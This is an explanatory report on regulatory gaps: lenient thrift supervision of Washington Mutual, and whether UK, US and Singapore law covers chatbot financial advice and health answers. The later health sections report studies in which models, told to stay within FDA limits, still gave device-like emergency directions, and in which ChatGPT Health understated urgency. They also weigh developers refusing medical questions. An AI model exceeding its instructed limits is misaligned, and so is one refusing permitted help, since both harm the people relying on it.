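Countrywide fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage better than the other OTS cases, because it changed its legal category while its business stayed the same. But a thrift charter suited a mortgage company, so the change could have had more than one purpose. The change also can't explain most of Countrywide's bad loans, because the OTS had supervised the struggling company for less than a year when Bank of America agreed to buy it in January 2008.

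Washington Mutual was already a thrift and had no need to switch. With more than $300 billion in assets, it was the largest institution the OTS supervised. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) describes how the bank turned to riskier lending in 2005. By the end of 2007, option adjustable-rate mortgages made up 47 percent of the home loans on its balance sheet. For roughly three quarters of these mortgages, borrowers had stated their income without documenting it.

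OTS examiners noticed the danger. They recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, and the hours they spent on each examination rose from under 18,000 to more than 31,000. But the agency rated the bank 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. It took no enforcement action over the bank's safety and soundness until 2008, after large losses had begun.

Even then, the OTS let Washington Mutual shape the terms. A bank official drafted the board resolution that the OTS had requested in early 2008. Two OTS regional managers were concerned that it required no specific corrections, but their director approved it. In August, at the bank's request, the OTS removed an outside review of the board's oversight from a second agreement. The OTS signed that agreement on September 7 and closed the bank 18 days later.

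The OTS also resisted the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed. In 2006, the OTS refused the FDIC's request to send examiners, then relented about two months later. In 2007, it denied FDIC examiners access to the bank's residential loan files. An agreement between the agencies made such refusals easy, because the FDIC had to show that a bank was high-risk before it could get the information needed to assess that risk. Relations had been better before 2005, when the FDIC was the main supervisor of a smaller bank in the same group. The FDIC lost that role when the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual. The inspectors general do not suggest that the company intended this effect.

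The FDIC estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank instead, and the fund lost nothing.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the parent company of the insurance group AIG because AIG owned a savings bank, although savings banking was a small part of the group's business. AIG's worst losses came from a different unit, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. The government rescued AIG in September 2008. The case shows that a licence for a small part of a business can determine who supervises a much larger group, but owning a savings bank is not evidence that AIG wanted a lenient supervisor.

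### Evidence about the OTS's motives

The inquiries documented the OTS's fee income, its ratings and its resistance to the FDIC, but had less direct evidence of why its officials acted as they did. John Reich, who led the agency, called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent" while preparing to meet its chief executive, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Nation's *Regulators Who Ignored WaMu's Predatory Lending*. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate inquiry, saw a "clear conflict of interest" because the bank's fees helped to fund its supervisor. The Senate staff's final report found that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the firms it supervised, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011).

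Low losses also gave officials a reason for leniency that did not depend on fees. In a September 2005 email listed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, an OTS official wrote that it was hard to justify much more than "constantly nagging" Washington Mutual, since its losses had been small. The FDIC, which did not charge banks for examinations, recorded rising risks from 2004 but considered a rating of 2 appropriate until 2008 because the loans were still performing.

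Fees therefore cannot explain all of the leniency before 2008. They more plausibly explain the OTS's deference after losses began, but this is an inference, and rivalry between the agencies could explain some of the OTS's resistance to the FDIC.

Reich blamed WaMu's failure on a $16.4 billion run on deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The inspectors general agreed that withdrawals had forced the closure and called it speculative to conclude that earlier enforcement would have saved the bank. But they thought its risky loans would eventually have used up its capital anyway.

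Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over most of its work in 2011. Banks could still choose between national and state charters. Agarwal and colleagues note that many small banks reportedly moved to state charters after the merger.

### The case for several supervisors

Being able to choose its supervisor can also protect a bank from a bad one. In *Is Three a Crowd*, Rosen (2003) studied why banks switched among the three main federal supervisors and what happened afterwards. Agencies seemed to specialise in helping banks that were changing strategy to improve their performance. Rosen also found evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted "a quiet life" and tried to minimise their own effort. A bank with an unfamiliar new plan might have good reason to leave such an examiner.

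Agarwal and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that banks shop for softer supervisors. The two readings are compatible, because a bank files the same application whether it is leaving an obstructive examiner or a justifiably strict one. In Agarwal and colleagues' own sample, charter switches were uncommon and unrelated to whether a state or federal examiner was in charge. This is some evidence that banks don't routinely leave tough examiners, but the sample consisted of banks with good ratings, which had the least reason to leave.

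Another argument for having several supervisors of the same bank is that they can correct each other. CSBS described a "productive tension" between state examiners, who know local conditions, and federal agencies, which have a wider view. Alternating examinations might also save money if a quick state check filled the time between more thorough federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the system worked this way. State examiners often raised ratings that federal examiners had lowered, and they were most lenient when the local economy was weak and careful supervision mattered most.

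When the rotation began, banks that had faced both examiners every year started to see them in turn. Their ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts, and they held slightly less equity. This is evidence against making supervisors take turns, but also some support for having two of them examine a bank at the same time.

Washington Mutual also had a second supervisor, the FDIC, but it relied heavily on the work of the first, the OTS. In 2008 the FDIC finally disagreed and argued for a rating of 4, which the OTS accepted seven days before the bank failed. The FDIC could have taken its own enforcement action that year, but it chose not to because the procedure was so cumbersome.

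## Financial guidance from chatbots that no financial regulator licenses

American banks could choose their supervisor but had to have one. In Britain, the developer of a general chatbot has no financial supervisor, even when people ask the chatbot questions they might otherwise take to a licensed adviser. The law gives the FCA less support than one might expect for its view that these chatbots are outside its regulatory perimeter.

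### Three tests for a pension question

Suppose a 57-year-old woman has £60,000 in a personal pension that charges 1 percent a year. She asks a chatbot whether to transfer it to a particular self-invested plan that charges 0.4 percent, which would cut her yearly fees from £600 to £240.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. In the usual summary of the law, an answer to a user's question is regulated advice if it passes three tests.

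It must be a personal recommendation, meaning that the adviser tells her to take a specific step and either presents it as suitable for her or bases it on her circumstances. An example is "You are 57 and your fees are high, so move to this plan." A list of things to check before any transfer is guidance, which anyone may give.

The recommendation must also concern a particular investment of a kind that the legislation specifies, such as shares, fund units or rights under a personal pension. A remark that people in their fifties should hold fewer shares is too general to count.

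Finally, the person giving the advice must do so by way of business. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, explains this as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. A neighbour who casually recommends the same plan therefore needs no licence.

### The same question to an adviser, a bank and a chatbot

A licensed adviser who recommends the transfer passes all three tests and must make sure the transfer suits her. Her old pension might guarantee an income, for example, and losing that could cost her far more than the £360 a year she would save in fees. If the guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000, her pension provider must also check that she has taken regulated advice before it releases the money. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice is wrong.

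Her bank may instead offer targeted support, a new service that lets authorised firms make recommendations to groups of customers who share characteristics. For instance, the bank could suggest a course of action for customers in their fifties whose pension savings are all in cash. The bank would need permission to offer this service, and she could still go to the ombudsman. But the suggestion would be for the group, and the bank could not consider her own fees, guarantees and plans without moving into full advice.

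A general chatbot might ask about all of those things and then recommend the transfer. Its answer, like the adviser's, seems to be a personal recommendation about a specified investment. But according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically for financial advice would probably be inside it.

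| | Licensed adviser | Bank offering targeted support | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendation? | Yes | No, a suggestion for a group | Yes, if it uses her details to recommend a step |
| Particular specified investment? | Yes | Depends on the suggestion | Yes, if it names a plan |
| By way of business? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Permission | To give advice | To give targeted support | None, in the FCA's view |
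| Access to the ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No |

She might still have a claim against the chatbot's developer under consumer law, which is the main fallback here. Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that consumer legislation applies to any technology, but that its effectiveness can depend on the context and it may need further scrutiny and reform.

### The argument that chatbots already break the law

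The case against the FCA's view starts from the fact that, since 2018, the personal recommendation test has applied only to authorised firms. The government narrowed the definition of regulated advice for these firms so that they could offer more guidance without it counting as advice. It kept an older, wider definition for everyone else, partly to protect the public from scams. Under that wider definition, an unauthorised company gives regulated advice if it comments on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not it considers the customer's circumstances.

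Chatbot developers are generally unauthorised, so the wider definition applies to them. A reply that explains why the new plan is a better choice than the old one could well meet it. Mills confirms that the tests are the same whatever technology a firm uses, so automation is no defence. Online services that choose investments for customers by algorithm already need authorisation. Developers' activity also seems continuous and commercial, because they sell subscriptions and their chatbots answer financial questions every day.

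The best reply relies on the business test, which is stricter for investment advice than Mills' short explanation suggests. Under a 2001 Treasury order, people give investment advice by way of business only if they carry on "the business of engaging in" that kind of activity. A developer can argue that its business is supplying a general assistant and that financial answers are a by-product. This argument would also explain why the FCA treats purpose-built advice tools differently.

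The FCA's guidance lists several factors in the business test, including the proportion of a company's activities that would be regulated, which favours the developers, and scale, which counts against them. Mills estimates that about 9 million British adults put financial questions to general-purpose AI apps. Only about 9 percent of adults, or roughly 5 million people, receive regulated financial advice each year.

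Developers could also point to disclaimers in their terms of use, but this defence is weaker because both definitions depend on the substance of the answer. An answer can meet them even if the terms say it is not advice.

I think the argument for a breach is strong when a chatbot recommends a named plan to a paying user, but weak for most financial conversations, in which people want something explained. Only a court could settle whether there is a breach, and a prosecution is unlikely while the FCA, the regulator most likely to bring one, accepts the developers' position.

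### What the Mills Review found about consumers

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. He took written evidence in January and February 2026, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), and published his conclusions on July 6. He received 140 submissions, and FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds. In April, Yonder Consulting ran an online survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts, using quotas to make the sample representative.

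In the Review's survey, 26 percent of people agreed that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36 percent disagreed. Agreement rose to 57 percent among people who already used AI for their finances. The Review's summary describes the 26 percent as people who trust these tools for financial advice, but the figures measure opinions about reliability, not how many people act on a chatbot's recommendations.

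Actual use is lower. Of the people who had done at least one financial task, such as budgeting or saving, 16 percent had used AI to help, mostly for information or suggestions. Use was higher for difficult decisions. Among people who had shopped for, taken out or switched a pension in the past year, 29 percent had used AI, compared with 8 percent for car insurance. But only 5 percent of the sample had done any of these things with a pension, so the 29 percent is based on about 250 people. The highest figure, 45 percent for debt advice, is based on about 100.

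Two other results are more relevant to the regulatory perimeter. Only 40 percent of respondents knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general-purpose tool gave them bad financial advice. The rest did not know or believed that some protection existed. About a quarter of those who used AI for financial services had uploaded personal data or documents, and a recommendation that draws on someone's bank statements is hard to describe as general information.

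The evidence of harm is weaker. Debt advisers told the Review about clients who had first asked a general-purpose AI service, received incorrect information, and were then difficult to persuade to take a safer course. Consumer groups also reported poor financial decisions that followed inaccurate answers. These accounts show that harm happens, but not how often, or whether the same people, many of whom could not have afforded an adviser, would have done better without a chatbot.

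### Three pressures on the perimeter

Mills considers the activity-based perimeter broadly sound but identifies three pressures on it. One is that general-purpose tools can shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, so their influence can fall outside the protections. Another is competitive, because licensed firms must follow rules on conduct and advertising while developers may have similar influence without equivalent duties.

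The remaining pressure comes from how developers might make money. They could charge for better answers, take referral fees, or sell prominent places in a chatbot's recommendations. Mills worries that these business models could become established before regulators adapt.

The Review ranks uses of AI on a five-step scale, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts alone while a person watches. Mills expects many of the FCA's rules to come under strain only near the top of the scale, but sees pressure on the perimeter as soon as AI makes personalised recommendations and leaves the decision to the user, which a general chatbot can already do.

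Most of the regulated firms that responded to the Review were concerned about competing with unregulated AI platforms on unequal terms. They complained that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personal support that people can get from these platforms, which Mills lists under regulatory arbitrage. A bank that builds its assistant on a developer's model may have to withhold an answer that the developer's own chatbot will give to the same customer. The difference in treatment is real, though these firms also have a commercial interest in placing burdens on their rivals or loosening their own rules.

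Showing that the developers arranged their products to get lighter treatment would require separate evidence. Mills had not observed technology firms trying to enter financial services "as a core business line". A developer could also use that observation to argue that financial advice is not its business.

The argument could become harder to make. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could connect their financial accounts, starting in the United States. In Britain, the insurer Aviva and the comparison site MoneySuperMarket launched apps inside ChatGPT. In these partnerships, a licensed firm can remain responsible for selling the product. But a developer that earned commission for sending customers to particular investments might come under separate rules on arranging or promoting deals, even if its chatbot gave no advice.

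### The proposed perimeter review

The first of Mills' seven priority recommendations is that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models outside its perimeter. The review would look at how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and at the risks of harm and arbitrage. Lawyers would examine how the boundary between advice and guidance works in a conversation, and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The developers' legal position depends on how that test applies, and Mills evidently regards that question as unsettled.

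One passage of the report recommends conducting the review within three to six months of publication, and another recommends finalising it in that time. That period runs from October 6, 2026 to January 6, 2027. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

Over the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers of three kinds:

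- The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring everyone who does it to become a fully authorised firm. Mills proposes that the FCA have direct powers under it.
- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives the Competition and Markets Authority powers over digital markets and consumer protection. Mills would give the FCA and other sectoral regulators direct powers under the Act too.
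- The regime for critical third parties, which covers suppliers that many financial firms share, currently deals only with systemic risks. Mills would strengthen it.

The first of these could fit chatbots best. For example, the Treasury could designate AI-generated investment recommendations, and the FCA could set standards for accuracy and disclosure without treating every developer as a financial adviser. It would be hard to define the activity so that it covered recommendations but not explanations, a distinction that already causes trouble.

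Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that Mills did not propose immediately extending the regulatory perimeter. Licensed firms still liked the direction, and International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes PIMFA, a trade body, as welcoming the attention to "a level playing field for regulated firms". Regulators could level the field by placing new duties on developers or by giving licensed firms more freedom. Mills also leaves room for the second option, suggesting that the FCA might later adjust targeted support so that firms can use AI in a more individual way.

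### The FCA's response in October 2026

The FCA answered in an October 19 speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu acknowledged that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She called on AI providers to help people understand the limits of financial answers through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers, EconoTimes reported, and the examples of good and poor practice it published for licensed firms added no new requirements.

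The case for disclaimers depends on how many people wrongly believe that financial guidance from AI is regulated. In July, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. EconoTimes reports that about 80 percent of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and that 44 percent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Grice puts the second figure at 40 percent of young investors.

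A good disclaimer might correct that belief and so make regulated services more attractive. But it would not give users access to the ombudsman, and it would do little for those who read it and followed the advice anyway. It would also be voluntary, because the FCA cannot impose conduct rules on companies it considers outside its perimeter.

Rusu said that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not name the seventh, and it is unclear whether the perimeter review has started. On October 22, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

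That position is hard to square with Mills' longer-term proposals, since direct powers for the FCA would probably require legislation. It also limits what a perimeter review could achieve. The FCA could still rewrite its guidance on the business test. If the guidance treated frequent, personalised investment recommendations as a business in their own right, it would bring some chatbots inside the perimeter without any change in the law. However, a court would not have to agree with the guidance, and developers would have good reason to challenge it.

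### Adviser laws in the United States and Singapore

American and Singaporean law draw the boundary in different places, but both also leave room to argue about general chatbots.

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, either directly or through publications. It could apply if the woman asked which funds to buy with her retirement savings, though it does not cover every pension question. The advice need not be a personal recommendation. In a 1987 release, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, treated almost any economic benefit as compensation and considered people to be in the business if they gave specific advice about securities on more than rare, isolated occasions. A developer with paying subscribers would find it harder to dismiss financial answers as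 a by-product under that reading than under the British order.

The Act excludes some advisers, including most banks and any lawyers, accountants and teachers whose advice is solely incidental to their profession. A developer's most promising exclusion is for publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied it to investment newsletters, largely because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that recommends funds after asking about someone's age, savings and plans is much closer to a personal adviser. The exclusion would better fit a chatbot that only summarised public information about a fund.

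Singapore's Financial Advisers Act 2001 covers advice about investment products, whether given directly or through publications, in print or electronic form. Anyone in the business of giving such advice needs a licence from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) or an exemption. Banks are exempt from the licence but must follow many of the same conduct rules. The Act also makes exceptions for lawyers and accountants whose advice is incidental to their practice, and for some newspaper publishers.

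In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines for digital advisory services, which use algorithms to recommend investments with little or no human involvement. A company that offers such a service in Singapore therefore needs a licence or an exemption, much as it would need authorisation in Britain. It is again harder to say whether the developer of a general assistant carries on a business of giving financial advice. The newspaper exception is unlikely to cover the developer, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user.

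## Health answers from products not classed as medical devices

Just as developers can argue that financial advice is not their business, they can argue that a general chatbot has no medical purpose. The medical argument is easier to win because device law classifies software mainly by its intended use, which is the purpose its maker states or implies.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules, and its guidance document *General Wellness* (2026) shows that a product's status can depend on what its maker claims. A product promoted for managing stress can count as a wellness product, but the same product no longer qualifies if its maker claims that it helps to treat an anxiety disorder.

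The classification matters to makers because a company that sells a medical device generally has to register it, follow quality rules and report serious problems. It also needs the FDA's permission before selling riskier devices.

The maker's description of a product is strong evidence of its intended use, but not conclusive. Under a federal regulation, the FDA can also infer intended use from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Under the wellness guidance, the FDA likewise considers advertising, the user interface and what the product does. A disclaimer can therefore fail if the software plainly does what the maker says it doesn't do.

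### A chest-pain question under American law

Suppose a 57-year-old American woman has had a tight chest since she climbed the stairs an hour ago. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot and asks whether she needs to go to the hospital. It replies that she could be having a heart attack and should call 911.

If the chatbot's maker intends it to answer such questions, the software is a device unless an exclusion applies. Two of the exclusions Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 are relevant here.

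The wellness exclusion covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to any disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes this software from products that link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition. An example of the latter is a sleep tracker whose maker says that good sleep may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The statute does not exclude the tracker's software, but the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against it if the risk is low.

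The reply about the woman's chest fits neither group, because it names a disease and tells her to take urgent action. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a condition, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A reply within those limits would be of little use to someone who might be having a heart attack.

The other exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

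1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

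The chatbot fails the third condition because the woman is a patient. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under older policies, it does not oversee some low-risk patient software, but it lists an insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes among the products it intends to oversee.

Neither exclusion covers the chest-pain answer, so the developer of a general chatbot has to argue that its product has no medical purpose.

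The FDA revised both documents on January 6, 2026, and reissued the one on decision support later that month with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size. The law firm Covington, however, concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the changes do not amount to a fundamental deregulatory shift. One change, which does not cover software that advises patients, lets software give a doctor a single recommendation without facing enforcement when only one option is clinically appropriate.

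### The same model in three products

The woman might get her answer from a general chatbot, from a health feature inside that chatbot, or from a doctor who uses a hospital tool built on the same model.

A general chatbot has the best claim to be outside medical device law, because its developer offers it for any purpose and the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A dedicated health feature has a weaker claim, because its developer built and promoted it for health questions.

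The maker of the hospital tool cannot deny a medical purpose, so it needs the decision-support exclusion, which it is unlikely to get for chest pain. In its guidance, the FDA treats software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack as a device, because the software gives a specific diagnosis and the doctor has too little time to check its reasoning. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

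The FDA might not enforce its device rules against less urgent uses of the hospital tool. For example, it does not intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules do apply if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

A tool built on a general-purpose model may have difficulty qualifying even for decisions that are not urgent. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. A hospital supplier that uses another company's model may not know these details. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*, another law firm's analysis, warns that the more a tool is a "black box"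 to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device.

| | General chatbot | Chatbot's health feature | Hospital tool for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Any task | Health information, but not diagnosis or treatment | Help with clinical decisions |
| Who acts on the answer | The patient | The patient | A doctor |
| Does the wellness exclusion cover a chest-pain answer? | No | No | No |
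| Does the decision-support exclusion cover it? | No, the user is a patient | No, the user is a patient | No, the decision is urgent |
| Likely status | Not a device, if the FDA accepts the stated purpose | Open to dispute | Device |

The software faces the strictest rules when a doctor checks its answer and the lightest when a person reads it alone at home, although the risk would suggest the opposite.

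Makers of medical products can get FDA clearance with a narrow design. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025. The product uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol determines the clinical content and a clinician supervises it.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced a health feature for its chatbot on January 7, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space where users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. The feature can then explain recent test results, help users prepare for an appointment or compare insurance options. It began with a small group of users, and OpenAI planned to extend it within weeks. People in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not join at first.

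OpenAI states that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it. This fairly describes much of what the feature does. A list of questions for a doctor is not a medical device, and summarizing someone's cholesterol results is very different from recommending that they start medication.

The description fits less well when a user reports symptoms. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. It says their work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. OpenAI also tests whether the model directs people to the right level of care. A company could reasonably do all this to make a general product safer, but it is also evidence that OpenAI expects people to use the answers to decide whether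 to seek treatment.

The FDA judges software by function, and one product can combine functions that are medical devices with others that are not. The agency could in principle oversee ChatGPT Health's advice on urgent symptoms but not its meal plans. Separating the two would be harder in a chatbot than in ordinary software, because a conversation about diet can turn into one about chest pain without the user opening a different feature.

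### Who must protect the woman's health data

American health-privacy law leaves a similar gap, but for a different reason. The main federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), is entity-based regulation. It binds health insurers, most care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them, but not others that hold health information.

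If the woman's hospital uses a tool built on OpenAI's model and sends it her records, HIPAA covers the hospital, and any company that handles the records on its behalf must also accept legal duties. If she copies the same records into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not cover that copy, because the developer is working for her and not for the hospital.

Other laws still give her some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. OpenAI has promised to keep ChatGPT Health conversations separate from other chats, encrypt them and not use them to train its main models. These promises matter more than a hospital's would, because they define much of what the FTC could enforce.

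The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. They must tell users and the FTC if someone obtains identifiable health data without the user's authorisation. The rule covers electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT Health seems to fit that description because it combines medical records with data from apps. An ordinary chat in which the woman only types her symptoms fits it less clearly.

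Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they do not need for the service a customer requested. A user's protection therefore depends partly on where she lives.

### Studies of the answers

The absence of device rules matters more because the answers are not reliably good. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, tested ChatGPT Health shortly after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers collected 960 answers by presenting each case in 16 versions, which changed details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms. The system recommended too little urgency for 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised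 seeing a doctor within a day or two.

That is a poor result for a product designed to judge urgency, but it does not measure the error rate for real users. The emergencies were variations on a limited number of written cases, chosen partly because they were difficult. OpenAI can also change the product at any time, so a result from early 2026 may not describe the current version.

Language models that give good medical answers on their own may not help people reach those answers. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally choose. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and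 the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent, which was no better than the group without them.

Those models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But users made worse decisions than the models' knowledge would have allowed, partly because they left out important details or did not pick up the right suggestion. A better model might ask better questions, though a test of its medical knowledge would not show whether it did.

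Models do not reliably follow instructions to stay within the law. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) told two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, to follow the FDA's conditions for decision support that is not a device. The models did so for preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave the kind of specific, time-critical directions that the FDA would treat as device output. Some of this advice, such as calling an ambulance, was suitable for any bystander, so device-like output is not always harmful.

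### Britain and Singapore

In British law, too, whether a product is a medical device depends first on the maker's intended purpose, as the MHRA explained in its 2023 statement on language models. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the MHRA added in 2024 that AI used for a medical purpose is very likely to be a device and must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 before it goes on the market. Those regulations predate modern AI, and by early 2026 the government had made no binding changes to address it.

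The MHRA plans to move some medical software out of Class I, the lowest-risk category, and to publish more guidance. It also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme for testing real products with the health service and other regulators. The planned changes and the Airlock both cover products with a medical purpose, so neither would bring a general chatbot under medical device law.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare covers a broader subject. The MHRA collected evidence for it between December 18, 2025 and February 2, 2026. The commission can recommend changes, but only the government and Parliament can make them.

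British users could not get ChatGPT Health at its launch, but they could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about chest pain. Keeping a specialised product out of a country does not stop people from asking health questions, and may only mean that they ask them in a product without the extra privacy controls.

In Singapore, the Health Sciences Authority regulates medical devices under the Health Products Act, which also relies on the product owner's intended purpose. In 2021, the authority and the Ministry of Health first published joint guidelines on AI in healthcare, which recommend good practice to developers of medical AI and to the hospitals and clinics that use it. But when a person consults a general chatbot at home, there is no hospital or clinic involved to follow the guidelines.

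### Should device law cover general chatbots?

One argument against applying device rules to general-purpose tools is that they give people access to health information. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Many of them can't quickly reach or afford a doctor, so the right comparison for them may be a web search or no advice at all. If device rules led developers to block medical questions, the woman with chest pain might never be told to call 911.

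In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include model developers and device makers, so its position is unsurprising, but it is right that an agency cannot extend its own authority by using a word loosely.

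A general chatbot is also hard to test in practice because it has no single task. People may ask it about any disease, in any wording, and leave out important facts. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The FDA suggested an answer to this objection in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on August 18, 2026. The paper compares these devices with doctors, who qualify without being tested on every patient they might meet. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a maker would first test the finished product on core skills, such as recognising emergencies and communicating clearly. It would then check the results in realistic conditions, for instance by running the product silently alongside normal care or by having clinicians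 review its answers to real cases.

The amount of evidence required would depend on what the software does and how serious an error could be. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though both are only information. The FDA would look at how a whole conversation might develop, since it can start with general facts and end with instructions. It would also count both overstating and understating urgency as errors, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not pass.

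Two other points in the paper are directly relevant to chatbots. Advice can direct a patient's actions even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA also suggests that software for patients may deserve a higher risk rating, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

This approach weakens the claim that general tools are impossible to test. OpenAI already does something similar with HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, but OpenAI chooses the test and decides what score is good enough. An outside regulator could set a minimum standard for a few dangerous functions, such as advice on chest pain, without asking a developer to validate every possible answer. Bean and colleagues' study suggests that testing for such a standard should involve real users, because models that did well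 when tested alone were of little help to the people who consulted them.

The access argument is stronger. A standard for urgent symptoms would still cost money to meet, and smaller developers might choose to refuse those questions instead. Refusals would harm patients if the answers would have helped them more than what they would do otherwise. The trial by Bean and colleagues made this comparison for three older models and found no benefit from using them, but the result could differ for stronger models.

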